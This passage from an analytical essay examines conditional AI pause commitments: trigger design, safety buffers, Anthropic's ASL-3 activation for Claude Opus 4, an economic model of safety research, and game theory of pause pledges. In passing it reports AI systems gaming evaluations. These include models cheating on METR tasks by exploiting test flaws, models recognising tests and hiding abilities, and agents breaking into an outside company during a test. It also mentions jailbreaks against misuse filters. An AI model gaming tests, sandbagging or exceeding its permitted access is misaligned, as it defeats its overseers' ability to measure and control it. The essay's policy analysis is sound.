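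The critics also disputed the claim that an immediate pause had no chance. One reader of Karnofsky's post cited surveys in which the public seemed to support a strongly enforced global pause. Another doubted that the public would keep supporting a pause long and broad enough to dismantle a company like Nvidia.

Karnofsky responded to the fear of displacement by arguing that politicians would treat the industry's standards as a minimum if they came to support strict rules, and that if they did not, having conditional pauses in those standards at all would be a major gain. His answer assumes that work on company policies does not use up the people and attention that could have built political support for something stricter.

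### Whether the promises moved politics

Two and a half years later, Anthropic withdrew its pause pledge, and readers of Karnofsky's 2026 post resumed the old argument on LessWrong. One commenter, who had favoured direct intervention in 2023, wrote that the safety community had two options that year. It could tell policymakers that AI was already advancing too fast and ask them to slow it down, for example by limiting the compute companies used for training. Or it could build tests to supply the "ifs" and work with companies and governments on the "thens". He guessed that about 60 percent of the field's talent and funding had gone into the second option, and thought it had found less political support than direct regulation. A METR staff member disputed part of this, saying that only two or three METR employees had come from full-time technical safety jobs.

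Karnofsky conceded that political will to slow AI as much as safety required had fallen well short of his hopes, and that some of the founding hopes for the policies now looked untenable. But he thought this counted even more heavily against calls for an immediate pause. He had seen roughly no support for limiting the size of training runs, but more for rules built around testing and conditional safeguards.

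Karnofsky and the critic were partly counting different things. The critic's direct regulation included legal liability for harm, licensing and bans on new data centres, and he judged a measure by how much it slowed the growth of AI capabilities and prepared the way for slowing it further. He knew of no state or federal proposal in the US that would work as an if-then commitment. Karnofsky thought it unfair to compare such a wide set of policies with one narrow idea. He thought California's Senate Bill 53 and the European Union's Code of Practice, which guides developers on complying with the EU's AI Act, had significant elements of the conditional approach. He also thought that laws designed expressly to slow AI had got nowhere.

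Senate Bill 53 supports him only up to a point, since California's legislators adopted the format without deciding when anyone must stop. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, doesn't fit neatly into either side's argument. The critic counted it as direct regulation because of its liability rules, but it would also have required companies to write safety protocols. He also conceded that many supporters of data-centre bans were motivated by environmental worries that he thought confused. The conditional approach therefore became law in a weak form, but we can't tell from this record what three years of campaigning for direct limits would have achieved.

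Hubinger said in the same discussion that his plan had always depended on regulation, which he now considered extremely unlikely, and that people should put less weight on it. At the start of 2025, a commenter on his original post had similarly written that voluntary policies were not "pauses done right", though policies enforced through international regulation might be.

Karnofsky had also changed his mind about the merits of a 2023 pause. With hindsight, he thought a global pause that year would have been worse than one when Anthropic's original policy called for it. Much like Amodei, he reasoned that researchers would have lost a lot of useful work on alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend), with almost no reduction in catastrophic risk. The critic agreed that a short pause in 2023 would have done little by itself. He would have supported one mainly because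 it would have made later pauses more likely, and he thought the best time to stop was at about the capability level he expected in early 2027.

If Karnofsky and the critic are both right about 2023, a conditional promise was better designed, because it would have saved the pause for a time when it was more useful. But the promise also had to stay in force until then, and Anthropic's did not. The critic argued that pausing early would make it easier for governments to pause again. Neither he nor Karnofsky had any evidence on that, since no government has ever tried a pause.

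### Terms that models may already have met

Early terms can also fail because their writers have to guess what danger will look like. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of the change, explains that the company chose conditional promises to deal with risks that did not yet exist but might emerge quickly. When Anthropic wrote the first version, language models were essentially chat interfaces. They can now browse the web, run code and operate computers.

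One way to test early terms is to ask what conditions people would have set some years ago and whether today's models meet them. An advocate of "retroactive" if-then commitments has done this for 2020. Someone writing then might have called for a pause if an AI showed what looked like deceptive or misaligned behaviour, or pretended to share its developers' aims. The advocate argues that models have now done this and have met or nearly met the advocate's other conditions, so companies should behave as though they had signed. They would then pause at least until safety researchers agree on the right safeguards and those safeguards are in place.

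Nobody signed these terms in 2020, and anyone who writes them now knows which conditions models have met. A cautious author in 2020 is unlikely to have dismissed AI agents breaking into an outside company during a test, as OpenAI's did in July 2026. But that author might have asked for more, such as evidence that a deceptive model could do serious damage. The advocate admits that in one case the AI's score fell short of the threshold, and replies that a developer should pause when a system looks potentially dangerous, without waiting for certainty.

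Promises that companies actually made are a fairer test. Under their published terms, the developers whose 2025 models might have helped novices build weapons only had to add safeguards, whereas the imagined terms of 2020 would have stopped them altogether.

The difference has two possible explanations. People may have lowered their standards as each alarming behaviour became familiar, in which case a commitment written early would have protected them from complacency. Or they may have learned that a model can deceive its testers in an experiment and still be too weak to do much harm, in which case the early commitment would have held them to a mistake. If people can revise a commitment, they can correct such a mistake, but they can also weaken the commitment because they have become complacent.

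### Promising before anyone knows how well safety research works

Even if the trigger is well chosen, a promise to pause until a model is safe commits the maker to a delay of unknown length, because nobody knows how much protection a month of safety research provides. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, imagines a regulator who makes two promises before finding this out. The first is a risk ceiling, which caps the monthly risk that humans will irreversibly lose control of AI. The second is a development deadline, under which no level of capability may arrive more than 12 months later than it would have at full speed, because a rival would need about a year to catch up.

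The ceiling is like an if-then commitment to slow down whenever the danger gets too high. The deadline is like a rival clause in such a commitment, since it limits how long the slowdown can last.

In Gan's model, an AI company divides its compute among customers, research that makes models more capable, and safety research. The total doubles every six months. The period he studies begins with an AI that fully automates software engineering and ends with one that beats top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. He writes the danger at any moment as

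monthly hazard = (h + k × v) × e^(−S)

Here h is the danger of operating the current model, k is the danger of each step to a stronger one, and v is the speed of those steps. S is the stock of safety knowledge, and each increase of 0.69 in S halves the danger. Going slower means fewer steps per month, but the total number of steps stays the same and the company spends longer with each model. A company that moves at a constant, slower speed and learns nothing about safety therefore increases the total danger.

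Gan takes his main numbers from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In it, the period lasts 18 months at full speed and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. These figures are judgements, and Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5 to 10 percent. Because he scales the ceiling to the assumed risk, a lower figure doesn't change his results on feasibility.

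Without any safety knowledge, the hazard from operating the final model would be 2.82 a month. (A hazard is a rate, so it can exceed 1.) The ceiling is 0.0492, or a chance of about 5 percent a month. Safety research must therefore cut the hazard by a factor of 57, which means halving it 5.8 times. At the productivity that Gan infers from the AI Futures example, with every chip used for safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months and the whole task takes about 17. The deadline allows 30 months, the original 18 plus the extra 12. If research is only half as productive, the task takes 34 months, and no policy can meet both the ceiling and the deadline. Meeting both requires at least 57 percent of the assumed productivity.

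That line is generous, since a company with every chip on safety research would never build the final model. In Gan's workable plan, the company does nothing but safety research for a year, then follows its original development schedule 12 months late. By then its compute has quadrupled, so the old schedule takes an eighth of its chips instead of half, and the rest can stay on safety research.

This plan keeps both promises if research is at least 69 percent as productive as assumed. At 69 percent, it leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe. Between 57 and 69 percent, Gan does not know whether any plan would work. Customers get no service for 30 months and lose 13 percent of the value they would have received over five years. If the regulator could rule out any productivity below the assumed level, a different plan would keep both promises and reduce that loss to 4.1 percent. Better evidence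 about safety research would therefore let the regulator keep the promises with a much smaller loss to customers, but a regulator who commits early has less of that evidence.

Gan compares six rules for pacing development, including two pauses that differ in what the company does with the idle research chips. The table shows the outcome of each rule when safety research goes worse than hoped, with changes in risk relative to full speed.

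| Rule | What the company must do | If safety research disappoints |
|---|---|---|
| Compute floors | Reserve minimum shares of compute for customers and safety | The delay stays at 12 months. If research achieves nothing, the risk rises by 5.4 points |
| 12-month pause, with idle chips going to customers or to safety | Stop capability research for a year | The length is fixed. If research achieves nothing, an early pause still lowers the risk, but one that starts after about month 13 raises it |
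| Lag on research models | Use only models 21 months old for capability research | The dates hold. If research achieves nothing, the risk rises by 16.8 points |
| Safety floor | Move compute from customers to safety research | There is no delay. If research achieves nothing, the risk is unchanged |
| Risk ceiling | Slow down whenever the hazard reaches the cap | The cap holds, but the delay grows from 12 months to 25 at half the assumed productivity and 52 at a quarter |

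Only promises about dates, such as a 12-month pause, can be kept however productive a company's researchers are, and nobody can say how much such a pause will improve safety. The company can also promise to keep risk below a ceiling, but then it can't say when it will finish. To promise both, it needs to know the minimum productivity it can rely on, which nobody has measured.

An early pause can lower the risk even when researchers learn nothing, because compute keeps growing during the pause and the company then gets through the most dangerous stages faster. Gan warns that this holds only if faster steps are no more dangerous than slow ones. The cap on hazard is also looser than it sounds, since a company that stayed exactly at the cap for all 30 months would face a 77 percent chance of catastrophe. The learn-first plan is far less risky because its hazard stays well below the cap for most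 of that time.

Gan's model also bears on the dispute over whether to pause early or late. In the main scenario, a 12-month pause with the research chips moved to safety works best at the start, where it cuts the risk from 75 to 15 percent. Waiting is clearly better only if stronger models make safety research more productive and lessons from weaker models also lose much of their value. If productivity triples and half of the early knowledge is lost, the best pause starts in month 9 and leaves a 27 percent risk, compared with 30 percent for an immediate pause. Karnofsky's argument about 2023 relies mainly on the first condition. The model suggests that he needs the second as well, though it cannot settle his case because the scenario starts with far stronger models than those of 2023.

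Gan assumes that assessors can measure the monthly hazard, which nobody can do today, and that the company obeys the rule. He also leaves the rival's behaviour out of the model.

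## Setting the trigger and preparing the response in time

The trigger in a working commitment has to be something people can observe, unlike the monthly hazard in Gan's model. It has to come early enough for the response to be ready, and be clear enough that a company with a reason to overlook it can't easily do so. These aims conflict because the earliest signs of danger are usually the hardest to interpret.

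### What can serve as a trigger

Developers have mostly chosen capability thresholds as triggers. They could also choose an amount of training compute, an incident, or their own failure to produce a convincing safety case. A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

| Trigger | How early it comes | How clear it is | How a developer could get round it |
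|---|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold | Before release, if testers look in time | Clear on paper, often unclear in the results | Test rarely or half-heartedly, or call the results inconclusive |
| Training compute | Before training starts | Very clear, since it is a number | Use more efficient methods, or add abilities after training |
| Incident | After some harm or a near miss | Clear that something happened, less clear whether it counts | Keep it quiet, or blame a faulty set-up |
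| Failed safety case | Whenever the rules demand the case | Depends on the reviewer | Write the case and judge it in-house |

A fixed limit on training compute goes out of date quickly. If the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold each year, as Epoch AI guesses, a limit that catches a dangerous model today will miss an equally dangerous one next year unless someone cuts it to a tenth. Compute works better as a cue to run tests. In version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025, Anthropic required a full round of testing once a model had four times the "effective compute" of the last one it had fully tested. (Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as raw computation.)

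Incidents are harder to dispute than test scores. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the break-in itself proved they were capable of it, and no benchmark was needed. But if the trigger is an incident, the response comes after the event, and with a pandemic pathogen the first incident might be the catastrophe. An incident is therefore a useful trigger mainly for dangers that show up in small failures before large ones.

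Anthropic's first policy relied on tests specified in advance. Its second, in October 2024, moved towards safety cases, which required staff to argue from the best evidence available at the time that a model was far enough below each threshold. Anthropic explained that predefined tests could miss new risks or be too strict, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. This change puts the burden of proof on the developer, but outsiders can no longer tell in advance which result would mean stopping.

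### Six capabilities worth a commitment

Most published thresholds came from companies that did not explain how they chose them. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024), Karnofsky set out criteria for choosing thresholds and proposed six. He wanted capabilities that might arrive fairly soon and could plausibly lead to enormous damage, meaning a real possibility of losses above $100 billion or a substantial likelihood of losses above $10 billion. He left out dangers that a company could remove quickly and cheaply, because it should do so as soon as they seem plausible, without waiting for a trigger.

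He paired the capabilities with what he called limit evals, the hardest tests that someone could in principle run within a year or so.

| Capability | Hardest practical test |
|---|---|
| Guiding a non-expert through making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon | Novices attempt harmless laboratory tasks of similar difficulty, with and without the model |
| Raising several mid-level state weapons programmes to the standard of a top expert team in 2023 | People with some expertise attempt safe tasks that normally need the best experts |
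| Raising a mid-level state's hacking to the standard of the best intelligence services | Security experts use the model to attack partners who have agreed to it |
| Finding valuable software flaws far faster | Researchers who hunt for flaws get early access, and testers see whether they find many more |
| Making professional persuasion far cheaper for each person persuaded | Experts design an AI campaign and compare it with traditional methods on volunteers |
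| Doing the work of a top company's AI research teams at similar cost, or greatly speeding up AI progress | The model attempts real research tasks, and the developer watches for acceleration |

Karnofsky thought the case for the two hacking triggers was probably weaker than for some others, because the damage was harder to estimate. He chose AI research as a trigger partly to give early warning. Developers were likely to work hardest on that skill, so it would probably appear before a general ability to do research in fields such as robotics.

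A limit eval also guides the design of tests that are easier to run. As long as a model fails those tests, nobody needs to run the limit eval. If a model passes even the limit eval, testers have no practical way left to show that it lacks the dangerous ability, and Karnofsky thought the developer should then assume there is a strong possibility that the model has it.

Few companies had run anything close to such a test. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers that July and listed only Anthropic as having run a controlled trial of how much a model helps people plan a biological attack. It listed "None" for Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI.

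Vague wording causes trouble even when the tests are good. Anthropic's 2026 policy set a threshold at AI that could compress two years of progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling the speed at which AI improves or doubling the productivity of researchers, which might speed up AI much less. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it meant the speed at which AI improves, according to its log of policy changes.

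### How far below the danger to set the trigger

A trigger set at the level where a model becomes dangerous comes too late, because a company needs time to notice that a model has reached that level and to respond. The safety buffer, which is the gap between the trigger and the dangerous level, has to cover all the progress that happens in that time.

Suppose capability doubles every 4 months. A developer tests its models every 3 months, each round takes 1 month, and the safeguards take 8 months to build. In the worst case, a model reaches the trigger just after a round of tests has started. The next round begins 3 months later and reports a month after that, and the safeguards are ready 8 months later still. The total delay is 12 months, or three doublings, so capability has grown eightfold. The trigger must therefore sit at one eighth of the dangerous level. In general,

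trigger = dangerous level ÷ 2^(delay ÷ doubling time)

If the developer has already built the safeguards, the delay is only 4 months, or one doubling, and the trigger can be set at half the dangerous level. The table shows the effect of changing one or two of the other numbers.

| Situation | Delay | Trigger, as a share of the dangerous level |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 12 months | 12.5% |
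| Tests every month | 10 months | 18% |
| Each round of tests takes 6 months | 17 months | 5% |
| Capability doubles every 2 months | 12 months | 2% |
| Safeguards already built | 4 months | 50% |
| Safeguards built, each round takes 6 months | 9 months | 21% |
| Safeguards built, capability doubles every 2 months | 4 months | 25% |

Building the response early helps much more than testing models often. A developer with no response ready also has to set its trigger so low that harmless models will meet it, and managers who repeatedly see this happen will want to raise the trigger.

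A developer can pause instead of building the safeguards early. If it stops improving its models as soon as the test result arrives, capability doesn't grow while it builds the safeguards, and the trigger can again be set at half the dangerous level. But the developer then goes 8 months without improving its models while its rivals keep improving theirs.

Eight months is a realistic time to prepare a large set of safeguards. Anthropic wrote in October 2024 that its teams were building the next level of protection, and it activated it in May 2025, a little over seven months later. Some of the security measures were already in place by October.

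The calculation assumes that capability can be measured on a scale where "half the dangerous level" is meaningful. Effective compute and the length of task a model can complete have suitable units, and OpenAI has proposed perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a shared metric. But there is no such unit for how well a model can coach someone through making a weapon. A model might be useless to a terrorist because it fails at one step of the process, then suddenly become dangerous when it learns that step.

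Anthropic's first policy called for a numerical buffer, a sixfold gap in effective compute between the company's tests and the dangerous level. By Anthropic's rough estimate, the effective compute of leading models grew about 35-fold a year from 2018 to 2024. At that rate a sixfold buffer lasts about six months, which would cover the 4-month delay in the example but not the 12-month one. In October 2024 Anthropic acknowledged that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish the buffer, because its techniques could not predict future abilities with confidence, and that it had relied on observation and rough forecasts instead. The new policy dropped the sixfold figure and asked for informal forecasts.

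The same revision raised the maximum time between full rounds of tests from three months to six, because frequent rounds had left staff too little time to improve the tests. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critical reading of the new text, accepted six months for the time being. It argued that companies should test the final model before release once models were closer to being dangerous and progress was faster, but conceded that this would delay releases and tempt companies to rush the tests.

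### False alarms and missed alarms

Lowering the trigger produces more false alarms, in which the developer carries out a response it didn't need, but fewer missed alarms, in which a dangerous model goes ahead without a response. The right balance depends on how bad each mistake is and who bears the consequences.

Suppose a catastrophe would cost $100 billion, adequate safeguards cost $1 billion, and a long pause costs $20 billion. If either response would prevent the catastrophe, safeguards are worth their cost once the probability of catastrophe exceeds 1 percent, and a pause is worth its cost above 20 percent. This is a reason to divide a commitment into stages, so that weak evidence triggers cheap measures and stronger evidence triggers a pause.

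The company pays for false alarms, but most of the damage from a missed alarm falls on other people. If the company would bear only $10 billion of that damage, through lawsuits and lost business, it gains from the safeguards only when the chance of catastrophe is above 10 percent. It never gains from the pause, even if the catastrophe is certain. A company that sets its trigger purely by its own costs will therefore set it too high.

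Anthropic's 2025 policy put the burden of proof on the company when test results were unclear. If staff could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, they had to treat it as having crossed. This rule favours false alarms over missed crossings, and it removes the incentive to run weak tests, since a weak test can't show that a model is safe. But the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy decided whether the evidence was good enough. They informed the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead and did not need approval from either.

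The cautious rule also does little to persuade anyone else. According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company found preset capability levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". It applied safeguards when it couldn't rule out that a model had reached one, but that uncertainty was a weak argument for asking the whole industry to act.

### Why the tests settle less each year

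Unclear cases are becoming more common because models are becoming too capable for the tests to measure. METR estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In May 2026 it warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks, and Claude Mythos Preview had already reached that level. A developer with a trigger at 40 hours could not have used these tests to tell whether a model was at 20 hours or 80.

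Some of METR's 2026 results also depend on how it scores cheating, in which a model passes a task by exploiting a flaw in the test. Suppose a model solves 45 of 100 tasks honestly and cheats on another 25. It scores 45 percent if testers count cheating as failure, 70 percent if they count it as success, and 60 percent if they drop the tasks on which it cheated. A trigger set at 50 percent would be met under the last two rules but not the first. None of the three is obviously right, since a model that cheated on a task might have been able to do it properly.

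Models can also sometimes recognise that they are being tested. A model that does might behave better than in real use or hide an ability, so a reassuring result would be weak evidence. Testers can underestimate a model even when it isn't hiding anything. Anthropic found in 2024 that some of its tests had left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities, such as letting it reason step by step.

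Tests for biological weapons have similarly become too easy. The system card for Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released with the model to report test results, describes a set of virology questions on which experts averaged 22.1 percent. The previous model had already outscored the experts, so the questions could no longer show that a new model was safe. In Anthropic's safety tests for software engineering, one task could rule out danger only if a model succeeded in fewer than 20 percent of attempts. Opus 4 succeeded in 15 of 46, and Anthropic stopped using the task for this purpose.

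By February 2026 Anthropic had the same problem with automated research. It decided that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully replace a junior researcher. If the model had reached that threshold, Anthropic would have had to make a detailed case that it would not pursue harmful aims of its own. But Anthropic wrote that ruling out this capability was becoming steadily harder and required judgements "more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway. That was a sensible response to doubt, though the company still judged for itself that the model had not reached the threshold.

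### Claude Opus 4 and the ASL-3 safeguards

The clearest example of a trigger and response working in time comes from May 2025. Until then, all of Anthropic's models had run under AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2), one of the levels into which the company groups its protections. Its policy required ASL-3 for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

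Claude Sonnet 3.7, the previous model, had fallen short of this threshold but had improved at related tasks. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that Anthropic then decided to put its next top model under ASL-3 whether or not tests had shown that it was necessary. The company wanted the protections ready before it needed them, and it expected to learn from running them. It announced the change on 22 May, when it released Claude Opus 4 (Crouse, *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*, 2025).

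The response had two parts. The first was meant to prevent misuse. Anthropic had trained separate language models to check users' requests and Claude's answers as they were written and block dangerous ones. These filters covered only biological weapons at first, and were mainly meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing requests that reliably get past a model's defences. Before the launch, Anthropic had paid outside hackers to attack the filters on Sonnet 3.7. They and other testers found a few jailbreaks that might have worked, and the company worked out how to fix them. It also had slower monitoring to catch what the filters missed, and a way to exempt vetted scientists.

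To prevent theft of the weights, the company had added more than 100 security controls. An employee who needed access to the weights had to give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expired automatically. Another control, still preliminary, limited how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights. Because the weights are so large, a thief would need a long time to copy them out at that speed, and security staff might notice in the meantime. About 5.2 percent of employees worked on security or related tasks, just inside the 5 to 10 percent the standard called for.

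Anthropic was still uncertain whether Opus 4 needed any of these measures. In its main trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. People with only the internet scored 25 percent on average, while people who also had Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63 percent, 2.53 times as much. Anthropic had judged that a factor of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 or more would add significant risk. Opus 4 was below the lower threshold, but too close to it for the company to rule out danger.

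Each score was also uncertain by 13 points either way, so the factor could be as low as 1.3 or as high as 6.3 if both scores were at the ends of their ranges. Other tests gave mixed results. Opus 4 scored 83 percent on one long virology task, above Anthropic's 80 percent threshold for treating a model as dangerous. But it beat experts on only 17 of 33 questions about weapons, below the threshold of 27 and one fewer than the previous model. Everyone in the main trial made mistakes that would have ruined the plan.

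In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI asked how Anthropic had reached its conclusion from such tests. Anthropic answered that it had not concluded that the model was dangerous. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that the company was not certain of a severe risk but had not ruled one out.

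Anthropic called its activation of ASL-3 safeguards precautionary, which makes the step sound more voluntary than it was. Its policy treated a model as over the threshold unless staff could show otherwise, so once the test results were unclear, the company had to apply the safeguards. Anthropic's public announcement, *Activating ASL3 protections*, acknowledges this rule but presents the decision as proactive. A commenter on the critical post *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* was understandably confused about the difference between a model that had reached ASL-3 and one that the company was treating as if it had.

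Anthropic had changed the security standard eight days earlier. Until 14 May, the standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", and Anthropic had promised controls against most other threats from its own staff. The new version excluded all insiders working for a state and all "sophisticated" insiders. Anthropic defined a sophisticated insider as someone who has lasting access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access, so the standard no longer required protection against the employees best placed to steal a model.

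Anthropic recorded the change publicly and explained that the biological danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft, and that few employees were in a position to steal one. But a single employee who posted the weights online would give everyone an unguarded model. How much that matters depends on how likely any of those employees is to do it, which Anthropic did not estimate in the change log. It also did not explain there whether it could have met the old wording on 22 May. The change may have made little practical difference, because the controls that Anthropic did install, such as approval by a second person, also make theft by insiders harder, but it shows how easily a company can narrow a promise just before it falls due.

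Even so, the commitment did much of what its designers had hoped. Anthropic had the protections running on the day it released the model, although it could not tell from its tests whether the model needed them. But the response required fairly little sacrifice, since Anthropic kept its release and its customers and expected the filters to raise its computing costs only moderately. The case therefore offers little evidence about whether a company would accept a long pause when test results were equally unclear.

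### A response that is ready

The same policy said Anthropic expected to require ASL-4 protections for a model that could substantially help a state's weapons programme, but it left the description of those protections to a future update. Without a specification, nobody could estimate how long the protections would take to build, or how early the ASL-4 trigger had to be. In March 2025, Anthropic also dropped a promise to define the tests for each new level by the time it developed models at the level below. It later turned its higher security level into a recommendation for the whole industry.

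Building a response exposes faults that are hard to see in a written commitment. Outside auditors who reviewed Anthropic's early design for ASL-3 security suggested important changes, and limiting outgoing data required staff to find out how data was leaving the company's systems. At the launch, Anthropic was still working to close exceptions and bypasses in its controls. A company that waits until a model meets the trigger to begin this work will discover such problems when the dangerous model already exists.

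The people responsible for a response also need to know that it is their job. The 2025 policy promised written procedures for pausing training and for handling severe jailbreaks and security breaches involving the weights, along with exercises to practise them. An exercise for a pause might cover who can stop a training run at the weekend, what to do with the idle chips, and which customers keep their service. A company that has to settle these questions during an emergency may lose weeks. Paying hackers to attack a filter tests the filter but does not answer these questions.

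### Terms for starting again

A commitment to pause needs a condition for ending the pause, and the parties should agree on it when they agree on the trigger. Once training has stopped, the company loses money every day and has a strong reason to call almost any improvement sufficient. Its critics have the opposite incentive and can keep asking for more tests.

Restart terms also affect who will sign. The sceptical company in the earlier example signed because it expected to gain 10 and lose 5, based on a 5 percent chance of reaching the trigger and a pause costing 100. If the pause has no end condition and might cost 1,000, the expected loss rises to 50 and the company refuses.

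Anthropic's 2025 policy stated conditions for lifting its restrictions. If a model needed ASL-3 security that was not yet in place, the company would not train any equally or more capable model until it had installed that security and established that it was sufficient. It could then resume training even if the filters against misuse were unfinished. It could return a withdrawn model to customers once the filters met the standard. It could also remove the protections from Opus 4 if further tests showed that the model was below the threshold.

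Such terms are harder to write for a model that might pursue its own aims, since nobody yet knows what evidence would be enough. The parties can still decide in advance who will judge the evidence and when that person or body must review the pause.

The standard of proof should also be the same for stopping and resuming. Suppose a company must stop when it can't rule out danger, but may resume when it has no clear evidence of danger. An unclear test result meets both conditions, so the company could stop and then resume without having learned anything. If it stopped because it couldn't show that the model was safe, it should have to show that before resuming. It should also use fresh tests, because developers can adjust a model to pass the original test without making it safer.

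## Why competition tempts a developer to withdraw

A developer can have a clear trigger, a rehearsed response and fair terms for resuming, and still refuse to pause while its competitors are releasing new models. Economists studied this problem for decades before anyone applied their work to AI.

### Promises that stop paying

A credible commitment is a promise that others have reason to expect the maker to keep even when keeping it hurts the maker. The economist Thomas Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) gives the example of a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. The seller knows this, and so ignores the buyer's claim that he will go no higher than $16,000. The buyer then makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, which is more than the house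 is worth to him. The seller, who knows about the bet, has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale. The buyer gains by giving up his option to pay more. Schelling also noted a weakness in this strategy: the seller could pay the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet.

A company that promises to pause stakes its reputation in place of the $5,000. According to *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980), the book that contains the essay, the public has to see both the promise and what the company eventually does, and the terms have to leave little room for judgement. Schelling was writing about threats, and he observed that if the limit is vague, both sides will want to agree that nobody has crossed it, because carrying out the threat would hurt them both. A government that has threatened to halt an AI company at some threshold would be in this position, because halting the company would lose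 it tax revenue and perhaps a technological lead. It might therefore welcome inconclusive test results as much as the company would.

Schelling also explains that the "right" to be sued lets a corporation borrow money and sign contracts, since the other side knows it can go to court. A purely voluntary pledge to pause gives outsiders little power to enforce it in court, which is one argument for legal penalties.

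Time inconsistency is the problem that a promise worth making today may not be worth keeping when it falls due. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, illustrate it with a flood plain. A government wants nobody to build there, so it says it will not pay for dams and levees. People know that once houses exist, protecting them will be the government's best choice, so they build anyway and the government protects the houses. Patents have the same problem, because the government encourages inventors by promising them a monopoly, but once an invention exists, the public would be better off if the government cancelled the patent.

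A pause pledge resembles the patent because the developer, like the sceptical company in the earlier example, has already collected the pledge's benefits by the time a model reaches the trigger. Kydland and Prescott thought it hard to fault a policymaker who makes the best choice at each point. The problem, they argued, is that nothing makes later policymakers consider how people's earlier decisions depended on what they expected those policymakers to do.

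Their argument holds even when nothing unexpected happens, since the government knew from the start that it would want to protect the houses. A company that withdraws will usually say that circumstances have changed, and sometimes it will be right, for instance if a test turned out to measure the wrong thing. But when it signed, it could have predicted that its competitors would still be racing.

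### A game between two developers

Imagine two developers that have both promised to pause and whose models have both reached the trigger. The table gives invented payoffs for each combination of choices.

| | Second developer pauses | Second developer continues |
|---|---|---|
| **First developer pauses** | 4 each | First gets −2, second gets 6 |
| **First developer continues** | First gets 6, second gets −2 | 1 each |

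If both developers pause, they keep their market positions and avoid much of the danger. If one continues alone, it takes the other's customers. Each developer does better by continuing whatever its rival does, because it gets 6 instead of 4 if the rival pauses and 1 instead of −2 if the rival continues. Both therefore continue and get 1 each, although they would have got 4 each if both had paused.

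A penalty for continuing can change this. Suppose a developer that continues is detected with probability q and then loses F, so its expected penalty is qF. Pausing is then the best reply to a pausing rival if qF exceeds 2, and to any rival if qF exceeds 3. If the chance of detection is one in two, F must exceed 4 in the first case and 6 in the second. If secrecy lowers that chance to one in ten, the thresholds rise to 20 and 30.

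When the expected penalty, qF, is between 2 and 3, a developer's best choice depends on how likely it thinks its rival is to pause. At 2.5, a developer whose rival pauses gets 4 by pausing and 3.5 by continuing. If the rival continues, it gets −2 by pausing and −1.5 by continuing. It should therefore pause only if it thinks the rival is more than 50 percent likely to do the same. If the expected penalty drops to 2.2, that threshold rises to 80 percent. A developer in this range might withdraw because it doubts its rival will pause, even though it would prefer that both pause.

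Some people dispute that a developer would gain so much by continuing alone. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that the winner of a race to human-level AI might not gain a decisive advantage over the losers, and that racing makes nuclear instability and other catastrophes more likely. If continuing alone were worth 3 instead of 6, a developer would pause when its rival paused, even without a penalty, but would still continue if its rival continued. The paper concludes that racing is in nobody's interest, but its argument depends on cooperation being possible.

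### Pledges that depend on what rivals do

An unconditional pledge commits a developer to pause whatever its rivals do. It protects the public from that developer's models, and the developer can carry it out without knowing anything about other companies. But it gives a rival no reason to stop, because a rival that is sure the first developer will pause can get a payoff of 6 by continuing and only 4 by pausing too.

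A developer can avoid the risk of getting −2 by promising to pause only if its rival does. The rival then gets 4 if it pauses, since both pause, and 1 if it continues, since both continue. A rival that believes the promise and cannot hide what it is doing will therefore pause, even with no penalty for continuing.

A developer's promise to pause only if its rivals also pause fails when one rival refuses. The rival's managers may think the danger is imaginary and see no value in a joint pause. If they continue, the first developer is released from its promise, and the public gets no protection from either. This becomes more likely as the number of developers grows. Suppose five developers are each 90 percent likely to be willing to pause, independently of one another, and each promise lapses if anyone else continues. All five pause in only 59 percent of cases. With ten developers, the figure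 is 35 percent.

A conditional pledge also fails if developers can't observe each other. The rival can announce a pause, continue in secret and get the payoff of 6. A developer that expects this will continue too.

Even honest developers who can monitor each other may fail to pause, because if each promises to pause if the other does, both keep their promises when neither pauses. Someone has to stop first. Schelling suggested breaking a large threat into a series of small ones, so that carrying out the first few makes the rest believable. Developers could similarly pause for a month and extend the pause only if rivals join, which would limit what the first one to stop could lose.

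### When fear of disaster is enough

The game's payoffs are invented, and they include the danger of AI only implicitly. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) derive the payoffs from the danger itself and ask when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without government intervention.

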